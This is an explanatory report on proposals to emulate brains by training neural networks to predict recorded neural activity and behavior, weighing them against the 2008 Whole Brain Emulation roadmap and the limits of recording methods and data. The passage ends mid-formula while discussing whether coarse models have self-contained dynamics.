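# Brain models trained on neural activity as a proposed shortcut to whole brain emulation

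## Brain emulation, wiring maps and brain recordings

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means building a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Popular writing often calls it mind uploading. Nobody has achieved it for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. Most people who took the idea seriously expected to do it by preserving a brain, mapping its wiring down to the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), and simulating the result. In the 2020s, some people began to argue for doing it without a wiring map. They proposed recording a great deal of a brain's activity and the accompanying behavior, training a neural network to predict both, and then letting the network run on its own predictions.

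### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the usual reference point. It grew out of a two-day workshop at the institute in May 2007. The report describes an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal chains of cause and effect, whereas a simulation need only match the brain's outward results.

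Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that copying a brain takes far less understanding than explaining one. An engineer with a complete database of a brain's parts, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, could run the model without knowing why a given patch of cortex is organized as it is. Any higher-level activity that depends on those parts should emerge when they run together. They allow that researchers would need some understanding, at least to know which data to collect and how to test the outcome.

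The hypothesis holds only if there is some level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A programmer can emulate an old computer bit by bit and ignore the exact currents in its circuits because computers have this property. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict the large eddies without also computing the small ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants put the likely cutoff somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track ion channels, metabolites and neurotransmitters. They thought a scan would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers to support emulation at that level (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter).

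The roadmap also defines levels of success. The lowest levels are a parts list and a complete scan. Higher levels require a model that shows generic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep, and then one with the full range of behavior and learning typical of the species. An "individual brain emulation" has to resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom list conscious experience and personal identity above that, and leave them largely to philosophers. They expected work to proceed from worms through insects or snails to mice, larger mammals and finally humans. As a test along the way, they suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation can still do what the animal learned.

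### From a preserved brain to a running model

The structural route currently begins with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its fine structure, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Schons, describes images of 25 to 50 megapixels, with each pixel covering about 15 nanometers, and millions of such tiles for software to align into one volume. Other software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or fuses two into one. Correcting these errors by hand takes more work than any other part of the process.

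A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Complete maps exist for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain reconstructed so far are about a cubic millimeter each.

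A connectome needs numerical parameters before it can be run as a simulation. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of neurons but very little of the chemistry, such as neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels, that helps determine whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next, and how strongly. Modelers infer the parameters or tune them until the model reproduces recordings from living animals. They then run the model, ideally inside a simulated body, and compare its activity with recordings they had kept back, or its movements with the animal's. The structural route therefore also depends on brain recordings, to set its parameters and check the result.

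People excited about brain emulation tend to overlook these steps. In September 2026, after the research institute HHMI Janelia released a connectome of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, people posted videos of a "fly brain" playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, though nobody had uploaded a fly. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demos with available code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

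### What brain recordings measure

Neurons signal to each other mainly through spikes, electrical impulses that last about a millisecond. An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron in a brain for as long as the experimenter wanted. Existing methods fall short of this in different ways.

Electrodes record spikes most directly. A silicon probe inserted into the tissue measures the voltage changes of nearby cells thousands of times a second but cannot detect cells farther away. Surgeons have used such probes in patients during brain operations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a series of eight patients in which the probes isolated a total of 596 neurons, in recordings that typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

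Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that lights up when it binds calcium, and film the flashes through a microscope. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, but the resulting glow changes more slowly than the spike. With one widely used indicator, the glow takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and 150 to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Scanning a large volume takes longer, which reduces the time resolution further.

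Voltage imaging similarly uses a protein that responds to the voltage across the cell membrane, which makes single spikes visible. The signal is faint. In zebrafish the brightness changes by about 10%, compared with more than 50% in much calcium imaging. The strong light that fast indicators often need can also damage cells within minutes. But the method has improved quickly. In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned most of the brain volume of four young fish about 200 times a second and obtained usable traces from 12,935 to 19,039 neurons per fish, at best about a quarter of the total. The team had hoped to see the indicator working in every neuron, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

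These optical methods require genetic engineering and, in mammals, usually a window in the skull, which rules them out for people. Most human data are recorded from outside the head. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the blood oxygen that active tissue draws in. This response is so slow that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, which the skull has blurred over a centimeter or more. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the weak magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce.

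| Method | What it measures | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode probes | Voltage beside the cell | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons in animals; about 100 at once in a person | 10,000 or more samples a second |
| Calcium imaging | Calcium entering a firing neuron | About 1 million neurons in mouse cortex; over 70,000 in larval zebrafish | Often 1–30 images a second; 2 for the million mouse neurons |
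| Voltage imaging | Voltage across the cell membrane | Up to about 19,000 neurons in larval zebrafish; just over 300 in mouse cortex | 200 a second in the fish, 400 in the mouse |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | Whole human brain, with tens of thousands of neurons pooled in each cubic millimeter | Effectively one reading every 10 seconds |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Mostly the outer cortex, with millions of neurons pooled | 250 to over 1,000 samples a second |
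| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Large populations; no single neurons | Milliseconds, like EEG |

Because fMRI is better at showing where activity happens and MEG at showing when, some projects use both. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) outlines ten rounds of experiments for a predictive model of the human brain. In the first, volunteers watch, listen to and describe natural scenes while researchers record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner and MEG in turn. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that data collection will take five years, and also reports doubts about whether the model is feasible and how useful it would be.

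According to a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, the best simultaneous recordings cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*. In mice the record is about a million of some 70 million neurons, or between 1% and 2%. For humans the share rounds to zero, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep complete single-neuron recording of the human brain out of reach. Even the percentages for small animals are slightly uncertain, because estimates of the total number of neurons differ. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that a larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, while Wang and colleagues use an estimate of 78,000. A recording of 70,000 cells covers 70% of the brain by the first count and 90% by the second.

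The high coverage figures also come from calcium imaging, which blurs spikes. If "whole-brain" means more than 90% of neurons at the same time, no one had recorded a whole brain at single-neuron, single-spike resolution in any animal when the survey appeared in 2025, and a quarter of a zebrafish brain in 2026 is still well short of that. Recordings are also short, which matters a good deal for any method meant to learn a brain from recordings alone. The worm recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues single out cover about 150 neurons in the head, in sessions of 16 minutes. Across all the species they surveyed, the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life.

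### Learning by prediction

A neural network, in the machine-learning sense, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The name comes from biology, but the resemblance to brain tissue is slight. To train one on a sequence, a programmer feeds it the steps so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, and has it compute a prediction for the next step, *x*ₜ₊₁. The training program compares the prediction with what actually came next and expresses the difference as a single number, the error *E*. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how *E* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and the program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

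*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. After enough repetitions, the network's predictions reflect whatever regularities in the data help lower the error, including any that no one has noticed.

Large language models such as ChatGPT learn from text in this way, with word fragments as the steps. The same procedure works when each step is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of 70,000 zebrafish neurons in one frame of a calcium recording. A trained network can also produce new sequences. A chatbot, for example, writes by predicting a word fragment, adding it to the text and predicting again from the longer text. This report calls running a model on its own earlier predictions a free run. A free run is harder than predicting one step from real data because each mistake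 becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

Proposals to model brains often mention two further techniques, foundation models and distillation. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks with much less data. In neuroscience, they might train it on recordings from many animals and then adapt it to a new one. Distillation means training one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. The student can learn faster than it would from raw examples because the teacher's outputs also indicate which wrong answers were nearly right. For example, a language model acting as teacher gives a probability for every possible next word. Sometimes the student copies the teacher's internal activity as well as its outputs.

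### Why people want an emulation

Neuroscientists would like an emulated brain that they can take apart and restart at will, and clinicians would like one on which to test treatments. Neither use requires a faithful copy of a particular person. Much of the interest in emulation outside neuroscience comes from two other hoped-for uses that do require one.

One purpose of brain emulation is to preserve a person. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies and "digital immortality", provided that emulation is affordable and concerns about personal identity can be resolved. The copy would have to keep the person's memories. One that talks like someone's grandmother but has none of her childhood memories would fail at much of its purpose, even if a stranger couldn't tell.

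The other hope comes from people who worry about the safety of advanced AI. Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly through training and cannot easily check what goals result. A faithful emulation of a human would start with that human's motives. Someone who trusts a friend to act decently with a great deal of power would have the same grounds for trusting an accurate copy of the friend, at least at the outset. The copy might still serve this purpose if it lacked some childhood memories, but not if it lacked whatever makes the friend kind or keeps the friend's temper in check. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a looser version of the idea, that AI with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align with human values.

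A model trained on recordings raises two questions. Does it bring emulation in the 2008 sense any closer, or does it only apply the word "emulation" to something easier to build? And would the model have the motives of the person whose brain supplied the data?

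## The proposal to train an emulation on recordings

The proposal grew out of an essay, a forum comment and a forum post rather than a formal paper. A few years later, neuroscientists were presenting versions of it at workshops. The original aim was to use brain data to build better AI, and the goal of copying a particular person came later.

### From an average brain to a particular one

The earliest of these texts is Gwern's *WBE and DRL* (2018). Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, credited the idea to starspawn0, a Reddit commenter who had posted about it a year earlier. Gwern thought that people who discussed artificial brains wrongly treated training a network from scratch and scanning one person's brain neuron by neuron as the only options. A developer could instead train a network on an ordinary task and add recordings of people doing the task as guidance. For example, a driver's gaze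 shows which parts of a scene matter, so the network would not have to discover them unaided. More ambitiously, a developer could supply EEG recordings of listeners along with the music, or use fMRI to train a network to divide up its processing more as the human brain does.

Gwern wanted to find the general algorithm that every brain carries out in its own way, rather than copy any particular person. In the method Gwern sketched, researchers show the same images to many people and record their brain activity. The training program adjusts the network slightly toward reproducing one person's recordings, then repeats the step with another person's. The network should end up with whatever the brains have in common. On Reddit, Gwern also expressed hope that Sandberg's institute would consider this middle ground if it ever updated the 2008 roadmap.

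The version that promised a copy came in 2021. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had posted part of an interview with Randal Koene on the forum LessWrong. Koene, a neuroscientist and longtime advocate of emulation, had come to think that researchers would need to understand a great deal about human brains before they could tell whether an emulation was working. A commenter disagreed and offered a recipe:

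1. Record a great deal of a person's brain activity with an implant or other interface, and their behavior with wearable devices.
2. Train a model to predict future activity and behavior from past activity and behavior.
3. Keep the model going by feeding it its own predictions.

If *a* stands for brain activity and *b* for behavior, step 2 fits a function *f* such that

(*a*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ≈ *f*(*a*₁ … *a*ₜ, *b*₁ … *b*ₜ)

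and step 3 is a free run, with predicted values of *a* and *b* gradually replacing the recorded ones. The commenter called the result an emulated human. Byrnes replied that it would not be one in the usual sense, partly because recordings would miss most of the bodily signals behind human motivation. The recipe also has no place for the senses. What people do next depends partly on what they see and hear, so a model that could hold a conversation would need sensory input, in training as well as in the free run.

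A later LessWrong post, *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, gives more engineering detail ("ems" is short for emulations). Its author wanted to record volunteers using electrodes in their brains, gaze tracking and fMRI. An EEG cap would probably give too little data, and 100,000 implanted fibers per person would probably be too invasive, so the author suggested electrodes that barely penetrate the brain. The network would have modules arranged like the brain's main regions, plus a few connected to everything. The author expected the models to be more or less copies of the volunteers, and so advised choosing kind people.

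One reader compared such models to the talking portraits in *Harry Potter*, which stay as the person was when the portrait was made. The author more or less agreed, saying that the first models might lack long-term memory and the ability to learn but would still be useful, and that developers could add skills by training on later recordings of the same person. Models without the ability to learn would fall well short of the standard in the 2008 roadmap, under which an emulation should learn even if it resembles nobody in particular.

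By 2023, Gwern had also moved on to emulating individuals. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (2023), named after a type of neural network Gwern had proposed, describes training one foundation model on many people and every available kind of brain data, then adapting it to one person by scanning as little of that person's brain as possible. The plan depends on human brains being so alike that fairly little data distinguishes one person from another. Gwern expected the obvious version, a single huge network trained on everything, to fail because the data hardly overlap. For example, the single-neuron recording comes from one mouse, the EEG from another and the wiring from a third, and some regions have almost no data from any animal.

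### Why copying might be easier than building

The 2021 commenter mainly argued that training a network to imitate one that already works is easier than training it from scratch, and gave the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT made by distillation. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* extends this argument by ranking three ways to acquire a skill. Trial and error is the hardest. Imitating someone's behavior is easier, and language models learn mostly this way. Distillation is the easiest because the student network can also learn from the teacher's internal activity. On this view, a human brain makes a good teacher because it is already trained.

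The comparison with distillation makes the proposal look easier than it is. Engineers who distill a network can read every value inside the teacher exactly and run it on any input as often as they like. DistilBERT's developers also initialized the student with some of the teacher's weights. Nobody can rerun a brain, and recordings in mice cover at most about 2% of the neurons. The post's author recognized this problem and suggested first testing the method without brains, by distilling an ordinary AI model while showing the student only a noisy, compressed version of the teacher's internal activity. Researchers could add noise and hide more of the activity until the method failed. If it failed while the data was still much better than brain recordings, there would be little point in the implants.

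The second argument is that internal recordings give a network intermediate targets, whereas a network trained only on outputs has to discover every intermediate step itself. A pupil likewise learns more from each problem by seeing a worked solution than by seeing only the answer, because the working breaks a long calculation into short steps. The brain has many feedback connections, which make networks difficult to train, and the post's author thought intermediate targets might also stabilize the training of such networks.

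Some of the early experiments that Gwern's 2018 essay lists as support did not work, though Gwern thought they had and found that striking. Several papers had reported that EEG recordings of people looking at pictures could help a computer recognize objects. Gwern later drew attention to a reanalysis by Li and colleagues (2018), who found that the experimenters had shown all the pictures of one category together. EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. The program had learned to recognize when a recording was made rather than what the person saw. When Li and colleagues mixed the categories at random, the method failed, and in a related test random numbers did at least as well as the features derived from EEG.

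Even if recordings help, AI developers may not want them. Byrnes pointed out in 2021 that developers could train on about 100,000 years of YouTube videos, whereas EEG data was scarce and expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, similarly concludes that emulations, including distilled ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. These are good reasons to doubt the hope in the "ems" post that brain recordings are the fastest way to capable AI. They matter less to someone who wants a copy of a particular person, since YouTube has little footage of most people.

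The third argument is that prediction requires no understanding of how a brain works. The approach in the 2008 roadmap was meant to work without a theory of the whole brain, but engineers would still need to know how each part behaves, which they don't need to know to train a model on neural activity. Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand brains, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). A working emulation would be valuable even if such models don't help.

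Koene's objection, however, was about checking the model, and it applies here too. The natural check is to hold back some recordings and test how well the model predicts them. A good score is evidence that the model works in situations like the recorded ones. Knowing what the brain is doing helps a lot in deciding which other situations to test.

### The lo-fi program

The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that funds early-stage technology, named these ideas and provided some funding for them. It held a workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxford in May 2023, recorded in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), and another in Berkeley in May 2024. About 60 people met there to discuss whether emulation and other brain technologies could make advanced AI safer. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, sorts their approaches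 into several tracks, including "hi-fi" emulation, which takes the structural route, and "lo-fi" emulation, which learns a good-enough model of the brain from recordings and natural behavior.

Three of the lo-fi talks described different projects. Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist then at New York University, planned to record rodents moving freely in open spaces and train a network of the kind used for language on their brain activity and behavior. Aurelia Song, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, outlined one model trained only on fMRI and another built from a connectome, and argued for combining them. Song compared the approach to weather forecasting, where foundation models have done well. Patrick Mineault, then at the Mila research institute in Montreal, mostly wanted virtual brains for neuroscientists to experiment on. Researchers could observe everything in such a brain, repeat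 an experiment exactly and switch off any part. A model for this purpose has to respond correctly when someone interferes with it, but it doesn't have to emulate a particular person.

A working group on lo-fi emulation, which included Mitelut, did not settle the central technical question of how detailed the recordings have to be. Its members wanted a chart of model quality against the spatial and temporal resolution of the data, and they wanted to test models by causal intervention as well as by comparing behavior. The first risks the workshop listed for the lo-fi route were a lack of data and the difficulty of covering all the relevant tasks and behaviors. Participants still estimated costs and timelines, including four years for a mouse.

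### Emulator theory

The fullest theoretical case for the lo-fi route comes from Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*. Mitelut begins with what most neuroscientists are trying to find. Let *x*ₜ be the activity of a brain's components at time *t*, usually the spikes of single neurons, and *s*ₜ the stimuli arriving from outside. Neuroscientists look for three functions:

*x*ₜ = *Q*(*x*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁)

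behavior at time *t* = *F*ᵇ(*x*ₜ)

conscious state at time *t* = *F*ᶜ(*x*ₜ)

*Q* describes how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next. *F*ᵇ describes how brain activity produces actions, and *F*ᶜ describes how it produces experiences. Mitelut uses experiences that a subject can report, because the reports can be used to train a model. Researchers who take this approach assume that they can eventually write the functions down, that the functions describe mechanisms necessary for the behavior or experience, and that finding them requires data at the scale of single neurons or smaller.

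Emulator theory drops all three assumptions. It divides the brain into parcels of any convenient size. The size is the granularity, *g*, and *w*ᵍₜ is the activity of all the parcels at time *t*. The corresponding equations are

*w*ᵍₜ = *R*(*w*ᵍₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁)

behavior at time *t* = *E*ᵇ(*w*ᵍₜ)

conscious state at time *t* = *E*ᶜ(*w*ᵍₜ)

Here *R*, *E*ᵇ and *E*ᶜ are whatever functions a training program finds in a large dataset. In practice they could be three neural networks. The first, NN₁, models how the activity changes, and the other two read its output:

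behavior = NN₂(NN₁(*w*ᵍₜ))

conscious state = NN₃(NN₁(*w*ᵍₜ))

NN₁ distinguishes an emulator, in Mitelut's sense, from a program that only imitates an animal's movements, because an emulator must also model the brain activity that produces them.

A parcel could be a single neuron, the patch of tissue around an electrode, or one of the small cubes that make up an fMRI image. Mitelut defines an emulator's capacity as its accuracy in predicting behavior and brain activity in data it has not seen. He expects capacity to rise with smaller parcels and more data. At some level of capacity the emulator would match the animal's behavior, and at another it would have the animal's conscious states, but those levels are guesses for now. He doubts that current fMRI is good enough, but sees no theoretical reason why a perfect emulator could not be trained on enough of its data.

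That last claim is hard to accept. Two states of a brain may look the same at granularity *g* but lead to different actions. *R* then receives the same input in both cases, so it can at best learn the odds of each action. A longer history of recordings may help tell the two states apart, but if the measurements never captured the difference, more data of the same kind will only make the estimated odds more precise. Coarse recordings would suffice only if the 2008 roadmap's scale separation held at that coarse level, and participants in its workshop put the likely cutoff at a scale far finer than fMRI can resolve.

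Mitelut also describes an "ideal emulator", with arbitrarily fine granularity and unlimited data, and takes as an axiom that no test could distinguish it from the animal. He links this to the universal approximation theorem, a mathematical result that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a realistic dataset contains enough information to pick them out.

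### Whether the causal path matters

The central conjecture of emulator theory is that behavior and conscious states do not depend on the causal path by which the brain reached them. If a sequence of neural activity is enough to produce an experience, it will do so whether the brain's own connections or an outside device caused the sequence.

Mitelut's evidence comes from perturbation, in which experimenters switch neurons on or off. Surgeons can bring on emotions, visual images, speech and an urge to act by applying current to the brains of awake patients. Researchers have used light to activate neurons in the visual system of mice, and the animals behaved as if they had seen something. Others reactivated cells that had been active during a pleasant experience, and the mice behaved as though their mood had improved.

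He then offers a thought experiment. Take a circuit of two neurons and record every spike. Cut the connections that normally drive the neurons and use electrodes to deliver the same inputs at the same times. The spikes will be identical, and the circuit has no way of telling the difference. Mitelut extends this to large networks whose neurons excite each other: remove all the internal connections, drive every neuron from outside, and the pattern of activity is still the same. He puts the general claim in the notation of causal models. If brain states *S*₁ and *S*₂ together produce a conscious state *C*, and earlier states *P*₁ and *P*₂ normally produce *S*₁ and *S*₂, then

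*C* ⊥ (*P*₁, *P*₂) | (*S*₁, *S*₂)

In words, once *S*₁ and *S*₂ are in place, it makes no difference to *C* how they came about.

The conjecture may well be true, at least for behavior, since muscles respond to the signals that reach them, whatever their source. But it supports emulation much less than Mitelut needs. A surgeon's electrode delivers a crude pulse of current, and living, intact circuits in the patient's brain provide nearly all of the organization that turns it into a memory or a sentence. Such experiments show that an outside cause can start this process, but they give no evidence that a model without those circuits could continue it.

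The thought experiment replaces the circuits with a recording, which can reproduce past activity, as a player piano reproduces a performance, but can't respond to anything new. To do that, the device driving the neurons would have to work out which spikes the missing connections would have produced, which is the role of *R*. The formula above concerns the step from *S* to *C*. An emulator also has to get from each *S* to the next, including in situations that nobody recorded, and the conjecture doesn't include a way to do this. Mitelut concedes part of this, writing that triggering some neural states from outside is not enough and that someone must show that emulators can learn to reproduce the causes.

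His more useful point is that such a model should be judged against how much the animal itself varies from one occasion to the next. Brains are noisy, and small differences between two runs can grow quickly. Even two copies of a perfect model would drift apart, so an emulator that drifts away from its animal has not necessarily failed. Nobody can say in advance how close the match must be, so researchers would have to set the threshold by experiment. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, a talk for Foresight, Mitelut proposed a kind of Turing test for whether a model captures an animal's natural behavior accurately enough.

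### Counting tokens

Mitelut also claims that ordinary laboratory experiments could supply enough data. Language models learn from tokens, the word fragments mentioned earlier, and he counts each reading from each parcel as one token. Fifteen rodents recorded without a break for two years, at 128 sites and 1,000 samples a second, would give

15 × 63 million seconds × 128 × 1,000 ≈ 121 trillion tokens

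This is about equal to his rough estimate of the amount of training data for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI did not publish the real figure.

According to Rao, Mineault equated a million hours of neural data with a trillion tokens and thought there might already be nearly enough data. A million hours is 3.6 billion seconds, so Mineault's rate is about 280 tokens a second, whereas Mitelut's is 128,000 a second per animal. *A Cosmic Echo*, a personal blog with another proposal for low-fidelity uploading, gives a guess of three to ten tokens a second for human brain activity. The size of Mitelut's dataset in tokens depends almost entirely on the conversion used.

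| Convention | Tokens a second per subject | Total for 15 rodents over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Mitelut | 128,000 | 121 trillion |
| Mineault | About 280 | About 260 billion |
| *A Cosmic Echo* | 3–10 | About 3–9 billion |

The largest count is the most misleading because neighboring samples are very similar. An electrode that picks up the combined activity of the surrounding tissue records mostly slow waves. A wave that rises and falls ten times a second hardly changes in a thousandth of a second, so each sample nearly repeats the last. Slightly more than 200 samples a second are enough to reconstruct a signal with no components faster than 100 cycles a second, by a standard theorem of signal processing. Taking 1,000 samples a second of such a signal multiplies the count by almost five and adds no information.

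Statisticians have a formula for a simple case. If each of *N* samples has a correlation of *ρ* with the one before, and the resemblance fades steadily over time, then for estimating the signal's average they are worth only about

*N* × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

independent samples. With a correlation of 0.99, 1,000 samples are worth about five, and 121 trillion shrink to about 600 billion. The number 0.99 is only an illustration, and a model of brain dynamics can learn from small changes that don't affect the average. Even so, the raw count could easily be too high by a factor of a hundred. Nearby electrodes also pick up much of the same activity, so 128 sites provide fewer than 128 separate signals.

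Text is repetitive too, but the software that divides it into tokens removes some of the repetition by packing common strings of letters into single tokens. Neuroscientists have no agreed equivalent for neural recordings. *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (2026) proposes using events in an animal's behavior to mark where one token ends and the next begins. Under a scheme like that, an hour of a mouse sleeping would produce far fewer tokens than an hour of it exploring.

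A large token count also does not show what the recordings missed. If 128 parcels divided a mouse's brain evenly, each would contain more than half a million neurons. The count does not measure variety either. The International Brain Laboratory's shared dataset covers more than 600,000 neurons from 139 mice, but *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) warns that datasets of this kind rely heavily on very simple tasks performed by animals with their heads fixed in place. Recording more hours of the same task would add tokens but very little variety.

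Continuous recording for two years, most of a laboratory mouse's life, is a long way off. Mitelut (2024) noted in *A blueprint for advancing neurethological research platforms* that the available wireless recorders ran for only a few hours at a time and needed constant human help. He proposed training rodents to hold their own heads still while a robotic arm replaced the recorder. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Aeon*, a platform for studying freely moving animals, can record brain activity and behavior for weeks or months.

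The same blueprint offers a good solution to the problem that spoiled the EEG experiments. If researchers pick their test data at random from a long recording, almost every test sample closely resembles one in the training data. Mitelut would let mice into new parts of an enclosure over several days, and test the model on parts that were not included in its training data.

### After the workshops

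Foresight announced in the 2024 report that it would launch a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain, with details to follow in the coming months. There is no public sign of rules, a launch or a winner. The prize was meant to accompany a proposed $20 million program of grants and a grand prize for emulation in general.

Mitelut, who had a Foresight grant, later founded a British startup called Netholabs. *Catalin Mitelut*, an entry in PL Network's directory, gives the startup's goal as the first digital twins of rodents and models for whole brain emulation. Elsewhere, PL Network lists Netholabs's ultimate aim as finding scaling laws (rules for how a model improves with more data and computing power) for emulation and human mind uploading. By 2026, Netholabs described itself as a company "building general intelligence at biological efficiency". It plans to record living animals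 and train very large neural foundation models on the recordings, which it expects to lead first to more efficient AI and more capable robots. This is close to Gwern's 2018 idea of recording brains to improve AI rather than to copy people.

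## Whether a predictive model counts as an emulation

Mitelut calls a model trained on recordings an emulator. Such a model might only be a simulation under the definition in the 2008 roadmap, however well it predicts.

### Behaving alike for the same reasons

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues adopted the roadmap's distinction and defined it more precisely. A simulation uses any method to produce the same outputs as a system when given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation does this by implementing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

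Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. It does well on subjects the diary covers and will probably fail on others. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the author would recall it or report that there wasn't one. The model falls short because a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify its author's brain.

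Activity-trained models, which are neural networks fitted to brain recordings rather than built from a brain's wiring, are harder to classify than a model trained on a diary. A recording contains more information than a diary and comes from inside the brain. But both kinds of model are trained only to make correct predictions.

### Requirements for a minimal emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that meets the minimum requirements to be a candidate for emulation. They grade how a model is built on seven scales, each running from pure simulation to full emulation. The table describes both ends of each scale and shows how it applies to activity-trained models. Plasticity is change in the connections between neurons, as happens in learning. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

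| Scale | Lowest step | Highest step | Activity-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Lowest step, because training sets the connections |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Usually part of a brain; at best most of a larval zebrafish's |
| Cell types | One type | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons | Usually the lowest step |
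| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | Usually the lowest step, because the weights stay fixed after training |
| Detail of each neuron | Simple units, as in AI | Neurons divided into compartments | Simple units |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Usually the lowest step |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Milliseconds with electrodes, much slower with calcium imaging or fMRI |

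These models don't meet even the lowest connectivity requirement, so they don't count as emulations. Most would also include fewer than the 90% of neurons required for a "whole brain" model. The Transmitter reports that a well-known model of mouse visual cortex used data from about 135,000 neurons. They came from several mice, and their total equals about 0.2% of the neurons in one mouse brain.

The low grade for plasticity reflects the data as well as the design. *POCO*, a paper on forecasting neural activity, reports that models trained across several animals or tasks to predict future activity have mostly used recordings from short, repeated trials of movement or decision tasks. These recordings contain little of the learning that takes days or years.

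Neural activity carries information about some of the anatomy missing from the model. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the mouse model in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* and also used it to predict a neuron's anatomical type, features of its branches and which neurons were connected. Related work can distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell from activity alone, according to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*. Predicting anatomy doesn't build it into the model, which still computes its predictions with identical simple units.

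Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or how closely a model's predictions match the living brain, as a separate question from whether the model qualifies as an emulation. An activity-trained model could predict very well without ever meeting the requirements in the table. A model built from a perfect connectome could meet all of them and still predict badly if its parameters were wrong.

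### How a coarse model could qualify

Mitelut would reject the comparison to a diary. He argues that a model of both behavior and neural activity implicitly captures the causal pathways of that particular brain, because it has to reproduce the activity that causes the behavior. He thinks it is too conservative to insist that people understand those pathways before a machine can generate them, and that experiments should determine whether a model can capture them.

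The definition leaves him some room, because if the modeler may choose the level of detail, nobody can rule out a coarse level in advance. But the table grades models on synapses and cell types, which in effect fixes the level. Someone modeling parcels of a thousand neurons each could accept the definition but reject the table's criteria.

But choosing a level does not guarantee that the brain has causal dynamics of its own at that level. Suppose *w*ₜ is the activity of the parcels at time *t*, along with as much of its recent history as the model uses, *s*ₜ is the input from the senses, and *x*ₜ is the full state of the brain down to the finest detail that matters. The coarse level is self-contained if

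*P*(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *x*ₜ) = *P*(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

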